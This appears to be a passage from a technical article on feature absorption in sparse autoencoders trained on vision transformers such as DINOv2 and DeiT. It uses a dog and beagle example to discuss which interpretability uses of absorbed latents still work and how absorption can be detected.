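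The idea comes partly from how attention works. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with positive weights that add up to 1, so its output lies in the region those vectors enclose. The layer adds up the outputs of its heads. This applies to DeiT as much as to DINOv2. But the residual stream also contains the outputs of the MLPs, which aren't weighted averages.

Fel and colleagues looked for signs of such regions in DINOv2. A straight line from one token to another soon moves away from any real token, while a path through neighbouring tokens stays close to the data. Mixtures of only ten archetypes per image also reconstructed the tokens as well as an SAE did, though it is easier to reconstruct tokens with archetypes chosen for each image than with one dictionary for all images. Fel and colleagues describe the results as "compatible evidence, not proof", which seems right.

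If dogs form such a region, absorption looks quite different. Let each breed have an archetype $g + s_i$, and let a photograph mix them with weights $z_i$ that add up to 1. Then

$$\sum_i z_i\,(g + s_i) = g + \sum_i z_i s_i$$

The dog component $g$ appears at full strength on every dog, although the network has no separate unit for it. An SAE with one latent per breed would be the correct code here, and the breed latents together would detect dogs. A separate "dog" latent would only cover dogs for which the SAE had no breed latent, so it would be correct for it not to fire on beagles, which have their own.

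This would mean that some of the measured absorption comes from looking for a single latent where the network has a group. It would also favor designs that give a concept several directions, as subspace SAEs do. The equation can be tested on DeiT by measuring the strength of the dog component across photographs well inside the dog region, where it should hardly vary. If it varies freely from one dog to the next, a separate dog direction is the better description.

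The same study shows that a silent latent does not always mean an object is absent. Some DINOv2 latents fire everywhere in an image except on a particular object, and classifiers use them. Their silence on those patches indicates that the object is present and is unrelated to absorption.

### Which uses survive

The two-concept model lets us deduce fairly clearly what an absorbed "dog" latent is still good for, but these deductions are not experimental results.

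The latent still shows that the backbone represents dogs, and when it fires, the image contains a dog. A researcher can still use its decoder direction to remove the dog component from any image's activation or to add more of it. If Fel and colleagues are right about regions, adding too much would push the activation away from anything the network normally produces.

Reconstruction survives too, because the SAE hasn't lost any information. So does any classifier that can combine latents. If $f_{\text{dog}}$ and $f_{\text{beagle}}$ are the activations of the two latents, the dog component is

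$$x \cdot g = f_{\text{dog}} + \frac{f_{\text{beagle}}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

which equals 1 on every dog, beagles included. A classifier trained on all the latents can learn these weights from labelled examples. It gives up the convenience of reading one latent for one concept, which is what made the basis attractive in the first place.

Absorption leaves the description of a single image mostly usable. If the "beagle" latent fires on a beagle and the "dog" latent doesn't, a reader who knows what a beagle is can still infer "dog". This fails when the reader can't easily infer the missing concept, for example because the absorbing latent has no obvious name.

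Absorption makes searching for similar images by their active latents work badly. In the backbone, a beagle and a terrier have a cosine similarity of 0.5 because they share the dog component, and a faithful SAE code keeps that similarity. With absorption, the beagle activates only "beagle" while the terrier activates "dog" and "terrier", so their codes share no active latents and have a similarity of 0.

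Any conclusion drawn from a latent not firing is unreliable. This applies to estimates of how common a concept is, claims that a network ignores a concept because ablating its latent had no effect, and assurances that a behavior never occurs. A study that traces how "dog" affects later layers would also find no connection for beagles.

For TopK SAEs, part of the lost signal may be easy to recover. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the 20 strongest latents, the parent latent had a positive score on 85% to 96% of the tokens where a specific latent fired but the parent did not, compared with 2% to 12% for random latents. On those tokens, the parent responded to its concept but fell outside the top 20. Reading its score before the cut could restore many missed cases, though using that score as a detector would first require measuring how often it is also positive when the concept is absent.

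A researcher with labels for the specific concepts can also check a latent directly. Zhang and colleagues counted tokens on which a specific latent fired and no main latent did. Across their TopK SAEs, this count correlated at 0.975 with the absorption rate from the probe method. On ImageNet, the count requires only the breed labels and the SAE's activations. It would give a quick first list of the breeds that a "dog" latent fails to fire on, and the researcher could then use the probe only on the doubtful ones.
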